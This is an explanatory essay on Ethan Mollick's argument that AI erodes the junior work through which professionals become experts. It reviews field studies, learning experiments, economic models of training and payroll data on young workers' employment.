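# Ethan Mollick's argument that AI threatens apprenticeship and how experts are trained

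## What Mollick argues and how his position has changed

Ethan Mollick is an associate professor of management at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, where he directs the Generative AI Labs and studies how AI affects work and education. He writes the newsletter *One Useful Thing* and has published two bestselling books on working with AI, *Co-Intelligence* (2024) and *Co-Existence* (2026). WBUR (2025), a Boston radio station, introduced him as having advised the White House and Fortune 500 companies. Lawyers, consultants and analysts learn much of their trade after they leave school, by doing simple work for experienced colleagues. Mollick argues that AI has removed the reasons that both junior workers and their senior colleagues had for continuing this arrangement.

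In this argument, apprenticeship means learning a profession by doing junior work for experienced people, whether or not it happens in a formal scheme like those for electricians or bakers. Junior work consists of the simpler tasks that firms give beginners, such as first drafts, background research and data cleaning. Beginners hope to gain expertise from it, meaning the knowledge and judgment to do hard work in a field and tell good work from bad. The economist David Autor (2024) shows what expertise is worth by comparing two jobs that both consist of preventing collisions. In 2022 the median air traffic controller in the United States earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380. Autor attributes the gap to the years of education and on-the-job apprenticeship that a controller needs.

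### The old bargain

Mollick describes the arrangement in Sana's *A case for friction, mentorship, and experimentation in the AI era*, a 2026 podcast interview. A middle manager gives a junior work she does not want to do herself. The junior does it fairly cheaply, and the manager can easily tell whether the result is good. The junior gets practice and also learns unwritten rules, such as whether the firm gives its hardest assignments as a reward or a punishment. By reading the work, the manager finds out how good the junior is. Mollick thinks even a bad manager teaches something this way.

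Apprentices learn by doing the work, even when nobody intends to teach them. The firm therefore needs no curriculum or training budget, but the learning stops when the work goes elsewhere. The economist Luis Rayo, speaking to Kellogg Insight (2026), describes apprenticeship as a trade of labour for knowledge. In his account, when AI does the same labour almost free, apprentices have nothing to offer in return.

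Mollick says that apprenticeship has "worked out well for everybody" for 4,000 years. That is generous, because plenty of junior work taught people very little. But his argument only requires that enough of it taught something, and that firms had no other system for training people.

### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the reasoning runs like this:

1. People become experts through trial, error and feedback on real tasks, which get harder as they improve.
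2. In the professions, those tasks came from junior work, which firms handed out because they needed it done.
3. AI now does much of that work faster than a beginner, and often better.
4. Juniors therefore pass the work to AI, and managers stop delegating it to juniors.
5. Organizations still need experts, because somebody has to judge what AI produces.

If all five hold, organizations are living off a stock of expertise that they have stopped renewing.

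The claim that AI does junior work better became more convincing mainly because of AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out a long task on their own once a person gives them a goal. An agent returns finished work without the constant steering that a chatbot needed, which might have taught the user a little. In the Sana interview, Mollick estimates that the programming tasks AI could complete alone had grown within a year from about half an hour of work to between four and six hours.

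AI does not do everything well, and its failures are hard to predict. Mollick and his co-authors use the term "jagged frontier" for the uneven boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly, which does not follow how hard people find them. In *Co-Existence*, Mollick (2026) says AI can win a Math Olympiad gold medal and write a legal brief as good as an expensive attorney's, but cannot reliably count the objects in a picture or say "I don't know" when it should. The legal brief is the most relevant example for apprenticeship, because law firms have long given drafting to their newest people.

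In Mollick's account, better AI leads to less learning because of the incentives it creates. A junior who struggles through a task alone while colleagues quietly use AI will look slow, and Mollick says in the interview that choosing to do so would be foolish. The manager gets quicker results from a system that never complains or fails to turn up. Both are acting sensibly, but the lost learning hurts whoever needs an expert some years later, which may well be a different firm. Mollick blames people's choices for this loss more than AI itself, and his remedies all require organizations to pay deliberately for training they used to get free.

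### Juniors who do not learn and juniors whom nobody hires

The fourth premise covers two separate ways apprenticeship breaks down, which can be called the learning break and the hiring break. In the learning break, firms still hire beginners, but the beginners deliver good work without coming to understand it. In the hiring break, firms hire fewer beginners because managers no longer need their labour.

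The learning break and the hiring break require different evidence. To find a learning break, researchers have to test what juniors can do without AI, preferably alongside a comparison group that trained without it. They can't rely on juniors' finished work, because AI may have produced it. Fieldwork, such as the studies of surgical trainees, and experiments can provide this evidence. A hiring break would show up in payrolls and job advertisements, but it is hard to separate the effect of AI from everything else that makes firms cut entry-level posts.

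Hiring and training can decline separately. A firm might recruit as many graduates as ever and turn none of them into experts, while a competitor halves its intake and teaches the rest well. Mollick's statement in the Sana interview mostly concerns learning. He speaks of the "junior hire" who would do better to use AI, which assumes that somebody hired them, and of managers who prefer to give the task to AI, which they can do long before they stop recruiting. Medicine has related terms for this, and "Deskilling and Never Skilling" was one of the topics Topol and Mollick (2026) discussed in November in *Ethan Mollick on AI*. Mollick's argument about apprenticeship concerns never-skilling, where an ability does not form, rather than deskilling, where experts lose an ability they had.

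### From warning to accomplished fact, 2023 to 2026

Mollick's early remarks on AI and skill were optimistic. In September 2023 he wrote that AI "acts as a skills leveler for a huge range of professional work", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. Mollick said that someone in the bottom half of the distribution for writing or analysis would become quite good with AI's help. Researchers have since found this skill levelling, in which AI raises the output of weaker workers more than that of stronger ones, in some settings but not in others. Mollick's remark describes what people can produce with AI but leaves open what they have learned, and his later argument developed from that question.

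Mollick first raised the worry about apprenticeship in *Co-Intelligence* (2024). In the chapter "AI as a Coach", he described a hidden system of apprenticeship that begins when formal education ends, and he considered AI a more serious threat to it than to homework. The chapter also draws on the psychologist Anders Ericsson's idea of deliberate practice, which means repeatedly practicing tasks just beyond one's present ability, with feedback aimed at specific weaknesses. Ordinary junior work provides this only by luck, so an AI that gives prompt, specific feedback might coach a beginner better than a busy manager does. This possibility is the subject of the chapter's hopeful half and explains its title.

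Two newsletter posts from the same year dealt with the value of people who are already experts. In one, Mollick argued that experts get the most from AI because they can spot its errors and instruct it properly, and because experimenting takes little extra effort when they do the task all day. As an example, he described two short prompts that he and a colleague wrote. They could see at once that the AI's answer on problem-solving frameworks was passable and that its attempt at tutoring was poor, because they knew what good tutors do. In the other post, which Willison also quotes, Mollick observed that AI is most useful where people can already spot its mistakes and least useful in the work that made them experts. This observation describes the problem of training experts, but at the end of 2024 he was still offering it as advice to individuals about when to use AI.

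During 2025, Mollick's argument became a claim about organizations. Sharda (2025), in *Redesigning Apprenticeship for the AI Era*, summarizes an interview Mollick gave that year to Joel Hellermark, Sana's founder. According to that summary, juniors were finishing tasks with AI, often without understanding the reasons behind the steps, and seniors were using AI for first drafts because new hires need so much context. In September, Mollick published the essay "On Working with Wizards", which compares agents to wizards whose methods nobody can inspect. Lauren Crichton, who interviewed him for Sana in 2026, credited him with identifying the paradox that each task a person gives to an agent is a lost chance to build the judgment needed to check the agent's work.

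Mollick makes his strongest statement in his answer to Crichton, where he says that the bargain between managers and juniors "all broke this last summer" and that the break "has already happened". The interview mentions GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that Mollick wrote about in April 2026, so "last summer" most probably means the summer of 2025. He supports the claim with two incentives and no measurements: every junior would be better off using AI, and every middle manager would rather use it too. "Every" is too strong even on his own terms, because a jagged frontier implies that some junior tasks still lie outside it. His dating of the break is best read as an informed observer's judgment about when the incentives shifted. Data would be needed to establish whether juniors stopped learning that summer, or whether firms stopped hiring them.

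His view of the role of experts changed over the same period. In April 2025, he wrote that it often takes human expertise to work out where AI is reliable (quoted in Willison, 2025). By November, he was describing a shift from the human who fixes AI's mistakes to the human who directs its work (Willison, 2025). In June 2026, in *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, he conceded that his first book belonged to a world of chatbots, in which person and machine took turns working (Mollick, 2026).

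The current version of the argument appears in *The Overhang* (Mollick, 2026), a newsletter essay from September. It lists four personal advantages that *Co-Existence* sets out for people working with AI: deep knowledge, wide knowledge, taste and agency. Deep knowledge is Mollick's term for expertise, which means understanding a field so well that intuition takes over, as when an experienced accountant glances at a spreadsheet and knows something is wrong. He argues that only specialists can learn the shape of AI's jagged frontier in their own area, and that deep knowledge also makes it easier to move from doing the work to managing it. The essay addresses people who have such advantages and are not using them. Its main implication for a twenty-two-year-old without deep knowledge is that lacking it has become a greater disadvantage.

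*Co-Existence* also describes three ways of working with AI, which Arnold (2026), in *Mollik’s centaurs, cyborgs and conjurers in practice*, applies to her own job in education. A centaur divides the task into a human part and an AI part, a cyborg passes it back and forth until the parts blur, and a conjurer delegates something substantial and evaluates the result. Using AI agents encourages conjuring, which relies most on a person's judgment but gives them the least practice in using it. Arnold reads qualitative research data and does the first round of coding herself, because she needs to know the material before she lets AI help refine the codes. Beginners need that first round more than she does, but they have less reason to see why it matters.

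### If AI keeps improving, why train experts at all?

The fifth premise is the most vulnerable to progress in AI. Training a professional takes years. If AI overtakes the best people in the field before the training ends, the effort will have been wasted, and a shortage of human experts would not matter. Mollick has been open about this possibility. In his 2024 post on expertise, he wrote that drawing out AI's abilities is a job for experts "for now". He closed with the caveat that most AI labs are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine better than humans at every task, and that if they succeed, organizations will soon look very different.

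In the Sana interview, Mollick gives two reasons for keeping people involved. Experts can tell whether AI output is good. People also add variety, which matters to him because he does not want one model's decision-making behind everything, even when its decisions are sound. He made the second point while discussing StrongDM, a small security-software company that bars people from writing or looking at code. AI systems write the software, other AI systems attack it to find faults, and people only approve the release. StrongDM has shipped products this way, but Mollick thinks it is ultimately the wrong direction.

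These reasons do not support apprenticeship equally. The argument from variety holds however good AI becomes, because a thousand firms taking advice from the same excellent model would still converge on similar decisions. But it only supports involving people, and novices can supply variety too. It justifies years of training only if the variety must also be good, which depends on judgment. The argument from judgment does support training, but it weakens as AI improves.

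How fast it weakens probably depends on the kind of work. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, reports Christian Catalini's point that the cost of generating things has collapsed while the cost of verifying them has not, so the boundary of automation now runs between work that can be measured and work that cannot. StrongDM's work can be measured, because software either passes an attack or fails it. Matuschak, in *What kinds of learning will be valuable in a world with powerful AI?*, makes a similar distinction. The knowledge needed to supervise translating a program from one language to another may soon be useless. But for ill-defined problems, such as urban planning or public policy, people often discover what they want only by working on the task, so someone still has to understand it from the inside. Rousse and Scapini, writing in the *Journal of Expertise*, argue that people should not turn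 over either judgment or answerability to machines. Their point about answerability is a claim about responsibility, so a more capable AI would not refute it.

A further difficulty with Mollick's own defence of experts is that expertise can become more valuable and harder to attain at the same time. In TIME's *How management and expertise can increase in value with AI*, he placed AI's writing at about the 80th percentile and said that even if it reached the 99th, a writer better than 99 in a hundred would still beat it. That may be true, but nobody starts at that level. As AI improves, learners must spend longer being worse than the free alternative, and employers will find it harder to justify paying for those years.

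Mollick's latest tests suggest that the faults experts catch in AI work are no longer simple errors. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged Anthropic's new model "almost" AGI, by which he meant almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He asked it to rebuild a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game. The AI also explained the effects of poems confidently without considering what Auden had said about them. It noticed none of these faults itself, but fixed each one in minutes once Mollick pointed it out. He admits he cannot always tell whether such faults reflect a weakness in the AI, a difference in taste or his own failure to say what he wanted. These are one skilled user's trials of one model, so they illustrate the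 need for someone to judge the AI's work but do not measure how great that need is.

The same trials lend some support to the claim that AI outdoes beginners. Mollick told the model to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year. It screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments, and designed a service to tell equipment sales representatives about upcoming park and water projects. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan by the end of a semester. Yet he stopped the experiment before the business opened because he worried that it would take money without delivering anything of quality. AI can be good enough to replace trainees but not experts, which is the combination Mollick fears.

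Trials of current models are weak evidence about the years that matter for training. Someone who starts a first job in 2026 will reach full competence in the 2030s, and will be judging the output of systems that nobody has yet tested. Training too few people would be a worse mistake than training too many. A firm that trains people whom AI later makes unnecessary has wasted some salaries and some of its managers' time. If firms stop training and AI stays jagged, they will need experts who take years to train, with fewer people left to teach them. This is a reason to keep some training even for readers who expect AI to keep improving quickly, though it does not settle how much, or who should pay.

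## Field studies and experiments on how beginners learn with AI

Mollick argues from incentives, while other researchers have measured what people can do after working with AI. Most of their experiments lasted an hour or a day, and the results conflict. The most detailed study of a real profession predates ChatGPT and is about a surgical robot that a person controls at all times.

### Surgeons who no longer needed a second pair of hands

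Matt Beane, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, spent more than two years watching surgical residents, doctors training to be surgeons. He compared how they learned traditional open surgery with how they learned to use the da Vinci, a four-armed robot. His fieldwork covered 94 operations, lasting 478 hours, in five hospitals, according to SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), a repost of his article. He then interviewed senior surgeons at 13 more teaching hospitals and residents those surgeons considered high-performing or average.

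An open operation usually takes four hands, so the senior surgeon needs the resident, who learns by helping and takes on harder parts over time. In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console about 15 feet from the patient and can do the whole procedure alone, while the resident clears smoke and fluid at the bedside or watches from a second console. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes a resident who would be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of a four-hour procedure. Beane told Masuda (2020), in *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning*, that residents got "ten to twenty times less practice". The practice was also worse, because surgeons gave constant public feedback and kept taking back control, which *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* (Beane, 2018) calls "helicopter" teaching.

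The surgeon in Beane's example knows that the resident needs practice, but also that she would be slower and make more mistakes. Mollick attributes the same reasoning to middle managers. The residents kept their jobs but lost chances to learn. All of them finished training legally allowed to perform robotic surgery, but few had learned to do it well.

Those few succeeded through what Beane calls "shadow learning", practices that bent the norms of medical training and that nobody discussed openly. Some residents concentrated on robotics from medical school onwards and neglected their general training. Others spent their spare time on simulators and recordings, and one watched an hour-long video perhaps 200 times. Some operated with little supervision, for example by moving to a department whose senior surgeons knew less about the robot than they did. These practices had drawbacks. If a robotic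 operation goes badly wrong, the team has to remove the robot and open the patient by hand, and Beane doubts that early specialists are ready for that. Residents who showed skill also got more console time, which left less for those who were struggling.

In his doctoral thesis, *Operating in the shadows*, Beane found that "only a very few" residents became competent. He relied on observation and surgeons' opinions, without a standard test of skill, so this is not a measured rate. But he watched real work for a long time and had open surgery as a comparison, which no experiment described below can match.

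MIT Sloan's *The War Between Technological Productivity and Human Skill* quotes Beane on when an expert will involve a novice whose help has become optional: "the practical answer is likely never." That lesson carries over to AI. Beane also reports fieldwork that Callen Anthony of New York University did at an investment bank. Junior analysts there pulled raw reports from software and passed them to senior partners, who did the valuations themselves. One group ignored this division of labour and worked through the valuations together. The group was slower and made errors that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned the whole process. The group also discovered that different software packages sometimes gave valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars.

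The surgery study is less relevant to the other half of Mollick's argument, in which juniors hand their own work to AI, because a junior analyst with AI can still deliver a finished report, while a resident without console time visibly has nothing to show. Technology also doesn't always push novices out. Amara's *How do we learn to work with intelligent machines?*, a transcript of Beane's TED talk, gives the example of bomb disposal. Junior technicians used to watch from hundreds of feet away. Now they steer a robot from a bomb-proof truck while the expert beside them talks them through the job, and Beane says they learn better than before.

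### Better output from weaker workers

Mollick's 2023 remark that AI levels skills came in the same month as the first version of an experimental study he co-wrote. In the published version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Everyone first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

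About half the consultants developed a new shoe, working through up to 18 tasks that suited GPT-4. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. On a ten-point scale, human graders gave an average of 4.4 to consultants without AI, 5.7 to those with AI but no introduction, and 5.9 to those with both. The remaining consultants got a business case that the researchers had designed to mislead GPT-4. Of those working without AI, 84.5% answered correctly, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also had the introduction. The model dates from April 2023, so these figures are out of date as a guide to what AI can do, but they still show skilled professionals following a plausible wrong answer in their own field.

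The experiment is also a standard source on skill levelling, in which AI helps weaker performers more than stronger ones. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, in *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), reports that consultants in the bottom half on the first task improved by 31% with AI, and those in the top half by 11%. Part of that difference may be luck, since some people who did badly on one task would have done better on the next without AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite two studies with different results. In a study of law exams, AI helped the weakest students greatly and made the strongest do worse. In a trial with small businesses in Kenya, AI advice helped the strong performers and hurt the weak ones.

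These results don't show whether the consultants learned anything, because they did an unaided task at the beginning but not at the end. The 31% gain was measured while they were using GPT-4, and they might have been no better without it afterward. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask AI for help. Predictions based on their AI-assisted performance overestimated how well they would do alone. Managers who judge juniors by their finished work are likely to overestimate their unaided ability in the same way.

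### Trials that took the AI away

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial of this kind, with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, another with a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and a third with only its usual materials, such as textbooks. All three groups then took a test without AI.

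According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, students with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than the group without AI, then scored 17% lower on the test. Students who got hints solved 127% more practice problems, but on the test the hints only removed most of the harm, so even a large improvement in practice didn't reliably show how much students had learned.

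PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* adds that most students with the plain chatbot asked for the answer, and that its answers were right only 51% of the time, so some of the harm may have come from students copying wrong answers. Current models make far fewer errors in school mathematics, which removes that source of harm but gives students even less reason to work problems out themselves. The 17% figure should not be applied to today's AI, or to adults whose employers depend on their work.

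In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied a setting closer to the workplace. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library that was new to all of them. Half had access to a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution. All participants had up to 35 minutes, were told to work as fast as possible, and then took a quiz without AI.

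The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, as InfoQ (2026) reports. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors, typically three compared with one in the AI group, and had to resolve them alone. If so, AI interfered most with the skill people need to check AI's code.

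Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, objected that people were treating the paper as proof that AI makes users "slower and dumber". The trial found no slowdown, and it tested about an hour's learning of one library. More than half of the participants had coded for at least seven years, and only four people had coded for less than four years, although Anthropic, where Tamkin works, calls the group "mostly junior". The trial therefore shows how AI affects experienced programmers learning an unfamiliar tool. The AI group did worse at every level of experience, but four relative newcomers are too few to show much about people in their first job.

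Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
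| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People in the three high-scoring patterns used AI to understand the task as well as to finish it. Typing out the AI's code by hand rather than pasting it made no notable difference, so the benefit probably came more from thinking than from time spent or typing. But these groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may already have understood the most.

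The logic-puzzle experiment has a similar weakness, because participants chose how much help to ask for. Those who asked for AI's help did worse once it was gone, and those who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more. Wu and colleagues partly addressed this weakness by varying the cost of a request, and found that lowering the cost led people to ask more often. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites lower unaided scores after unrestricted practice with AI in several fields, and tests ways of designing an assistant so that learners leave fewer answers to it.

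A problem in Shen and Tamkin's early pilots supports Mollick's account of incentives. Between a quarter and a third of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, despite explicit warnings. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings to get a clean comparison.

### People who learned more with AI

The strongest contrary evidence from a workplace comes from customer service. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

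The AI assistant sometimes failed without warning, which let the researchers see how agents performed without it. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that during these outages, agents who had been using the assistant still outperformed those who had never had it. The assistant had been trained on successful conversations, so novices picked up the best agents' habits from it, much as they would from a good senior colleague.

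Customer service may be unusually favourable to this kind of learning because customers ask the same questions many times, and an agent who remembers a good answer can reuse it the same day. The outage result shows that agents retained useful answers, but not whether they could handle a problem the assistant had never prepared them for.

*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that practising with AI can improve people's writing even when it reduces their effort. Its three online experiments on writing cover letters involved more than 7,000 people. Everyone had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing and finished with a test in which they rewrote a letter without AI. Their activities between the lesson and the test varied by group. In one experiment, people who practised with an AI tool typed about a quarter as much as those who practised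 alone, yet wrote better letters on the test. The advantage was 0.38 standard deviations, a modest effect, and it was just as large a day later.

In another experiment, the tool also beat feedback from professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience, though only by 0.20 standard deviations. In the final experiment, people who only looked at a letter that AI had rewritten learned as much as those who practised with the tool, which suggests that the tool worked because it gave people a good example to learn from.

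The scoring probably overstates the AI's benefit. The tool rewrote letters by applying the same five principles the researchers used to mark the test, so it showed learners what would earn points. The difference was smaller when readers chose which of two applicants to interview. They picked letters from the AI group 54% of the time, against 50% for people who had practised alone, and had no preference between the AI group and the group with editors. Practising alone was also a weak comparison, because a day later that group did no better than people who had not practised.

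The programmer Kent Beck makes a similar case for software, based on experience and reasoning rather than a trial. In the opening of his essay, given in Conffab's *The Bet On Juniors Just Got Better*, he rejects the usual view that juniors are too expensive because they ask questions and break things. Beck says that AI "collapses the search space" (quoted in Willison, 2025), so a junior who once spent three hours working out which programming interface to use can spend twenty minutes comparing the options AI has found. He concludes that managers should be more willing to hire juniors.

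His argument holds only if juniors use AI to learn while keeping up quality, instead of accepting whatever it produces, and the firm lets them spend the saved time learning instead of building another feature. It also assumes that the three hours of searching taught them little. Shen and Tamkin's results on debugging suggest that people build skill during some of the time that looks wasted.

### What separates the helpful cases from the harmful ones

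Effort alone cannot explain these results, since the people who practised writing cover letters with AI worked less and learned more. Lira and colleagues suggest that skill depends on both effort and how much the learner gains from that effort, and that AI can increase this gain by supplying good examples. A well-written letter shows the principles behind it, but they note that the answer to a mathematics problem or a block of working code often does not.

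This fits the other studies fairly well. Support agents could learn from a suggested reply because it contained most of what they needed to know. The Turkish students needed to learn the steps, which they could skip when AI gave them the answer, and the programmers needed practice in getting unstuck. AI seems to help when people can learn a skill by studying the finished product, and to do harm when the skill is a process that AI carries out for them.

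Most junior professional work requires both kinds of skill. If the explanation is right, a new lawyer could learn the structure and tone of a good memo from AI drafts without learning to notice that an important case is missing. The lawyer's memos and some of their skills would improve, which would make the gap harder for a supervisor to see.

The learner's habits matter too. Of the 24 AI users whom Shen and Tamkin classified, half followed high-scoring patterns, even though they had been told to hurry and had no professional reason to learn Trio. That counts against the strongest version of Mollick's claim, in which every junior hands the work over. But they were using a chatbot, so they at least had to write questions. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to do more harm, because agents require less input from the person. People who had AI write the code and then asked questions to understand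 it also took about four and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, a difference that a manager who measures speed would notice on a half-hour task.

The control groups also make these trials hard to apply to apprenticeship. Most compared AI with working alone, using a textbook or a web search, whereas a junior in a traditional apprenticeship had an experienced colleague who assigned the work and read it. Only Lira and colleagues included feedback from human experts, and it came once, in writing, from editors the learners never met. A firm might therefore lose more than these trials suggest if it replaces a good mentor with AI, or less if its juniors never had one.

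None of these studies followed beginners until they became experts. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz within the hour, Lira and colleagues waited a day at most, and even Beane's two years of fieldwork are shorter than a surgeon's training. A beginner who scores 17 points lower after one session might catch up the next time they meet the same problem, or might fall further behind if harder work depends on basics they never learned. Finding out would take a study that tracks novices inside a real company for months or years, which Shen and Tamkin call for.

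## Economic models and hiring data on junior jobs

Beginners can learn on the job only if a firm hires them. Long before AI, economists explained why firms train beginners, and their explanation shows how cheap machine labour could end both the hiring and the learning.

### Why firms paid for skills that rivals could poach

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that when workers leave a firm, they take their general skills, which many employers can use. A bank that teaches an analyst to value companies may lose her to a competitor that spent nothing on her training and can therefore offer her higher pay. This makes firms unwilling to pay for general training, so Becker concluded that workers pay for it themselves by accepting low wages while they learn.

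Junior work made training affordable for both the firm and the trainee. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. The fees cover her salary and training before a rival can hire her away, and she accepts less than her work brings in because she expects to earn more later. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm no longer has those fees to pay for her training.

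Patrick Harker, a Wharton professor who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia for a decade, argues in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* (2026) that much junior work was unproductive. Partners checked associates' documents and often redid them, and senior doctors repeated the patient histories that residents had taken. He thinks firms accepted this because they wanted future partners, and the juniors' output helped offset the cost.

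Garicano and Harker both expect AI to reduce junior hiring, but they differ on how much. A firm that hired associates only to review contracts has no reason to keep hiring them, while a firm that wanted future partners still does but has to decide whether they are worth the higher price.

### When training still pays

Garicano and Luis Rayo built a model of that decision. According to Kellogg Insight, they assume that an apprentice cannot pay for training in advance and cannot simply promise to pay later. The firm therefore passes on its knowledge gradually in exchange for work. AI raises the amount a junior must know before her work is worth anything to the firm. It also raises the amount a fully trained person can produce.

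In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) define an "expertise leverage ratio" as the value of a trained worker using AI divided by what AI produces alone. If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, apprenticeship is guaranteed to be at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI. For example, if AI alone produces 100, the guarantee holds when a trained worker with AI produces 300, a ratio of 3, but not when she produces 200, a ratio of 2.

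A simplified case shows where e comes from. Suppose juniors work unpaid during training, can leave at any time with what they know, and discount future income at 10% a year. A junior who knows nearly everything has little reason to stay, so the firm has to hold some knowledge back. If it holds back more, she stays longer but produces less in the meantime. With T years of training left, she will stay only if her current output is at most e^(−0.1T) of an expert's. If the whole training lasts T years, the firm's total gain is proportional to T × e^(−0.1T), which is highest when T is 10. The junior then starts at 1/e, or about 37%, of an expert's output.

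If an expert produces 300, the firm would start its junior at an output of about 110. AI alone produces only 100, so the firm can train her as it did before AI. If an expert produces 200, the firm would want to start her at about 74, but AI already produces more than that at almost no cost. She has to start at 100, which leaves only about seven years of training for her to earn through her work. If AI then improves to 150 while the expert stays at 200, about three years remain.

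Garicano and Rayo call this compression. When training is shorter, the firm gets fewer years of work in return for its knowledge, and they warn that further advances in AI could then cause apprenticeship to collapse. A ratio below e removes the guarantee that training is profitable, but it can still be profitable if AI has raised the expert's output enough to compensate. A revised version of their paper compares the graduate with a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI, and the threshold is the same.

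In the model, the bargain survives AI's takeover of junior work if AI raises experts' output fast enough. Mollick treats the takeover alone as enough to break the bargain, though he also says that experts get the most from AI. To find out whether they gain enough, a firm would have to measure what its experts produce with AI and what AI produces without them, and both change with every new AI model.

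### How firms can run short of experts together

Garicano and Rayo model one expert and one novice, while Zhang's *The Broken Job Ladder* (2026) models many firms making the same choice. In Zhang's model, people become senior professionals only by doing routine work under supervision. Before AI, firms needed that work done anyway, so the training came at no extra cost. Once a machine does the work for less than a junior costs, a firm that still trains juniors pays the difference.

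If wages could fall freely, graduates would cover the cost of their training by accepting lower starting salaries, because a growing shortage of senior workers would raise the pay they could expect later. But graduates have living costs, the law limits unpaid work, and private lenders do not accept a future career as collateral. When starting pay cannot fall far enough, the firm has to cover the difference. It may choose not to because rivals could poach the people it trains, or because its managers care mainly about results in the next year or two.

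Suppose training a junior costs a firm 50 more than using AI, and produces an expert worth 80 to whichever firm employs her. If the firm expects to keep half the people it trains, its expected return is 40, so it is better off not training. Other firms make the same calculation, and together they lose experts who would have been worth more than the cost of training them. Rising pay for seniors keeps some firms training, so the supply of experts shrinks but doesn't disappear. Even so, Zhang finds that the economy can end up worse off than it would have been without AI. If the obstacle to training is a lack of credit, lending to apprentices would restore the better outcome.

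Expertise could be lost even if the number of junior jobs holds steady. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) presents a model in which novices acquire the skill of whichever expert they work for, and the best experts train several novices at once. Automation lets those experts manage with fewer novices, and the displaced novices find jobs with less skilled experts. Output rises immediately and junior employment need not fall, but growth slows because the next generation has learned from worse mentors.

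The effect reverses if AI lets the best experts take on so much extra work that they need more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the harmful case better, but the evidence on where displaced juniors go is anecdotal. It includes reports of graduates joining mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them.

### What payroll records show

The most prominent hiring data come from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Erik Brynjolfsson, who also co-wrote the customer-service study, analysed ADP's records with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They compared workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations, where AI could do a large share of the tasks, with workers of the same age in less exposed ones. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, according to GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment*.

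*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment in the young, exposed group had fallen by 16% relative to the less exposed group, after adjusting for changes affecting each firm as a whole. Experienced workers' employment remained stable. An August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), put the gap at 19% in June 2026, up from 15% a year earlier. These newer figures come from a simpler comparison without the firm-level adjustment, so they are not directly comparable with the 16%.

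Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. About half of the 19% gap between the two groups therefore comes from growth in less exposed jobs rather than from job losses.

Several details fit Mollick's account. Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, and dismissals and resignations contributed little. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Employment fell among young workers in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while it grew among experienced workers in jobs that rely on practice and mentoring. Employers seem to want skills learned through experience, even as they hire fewer young people who could develop them.

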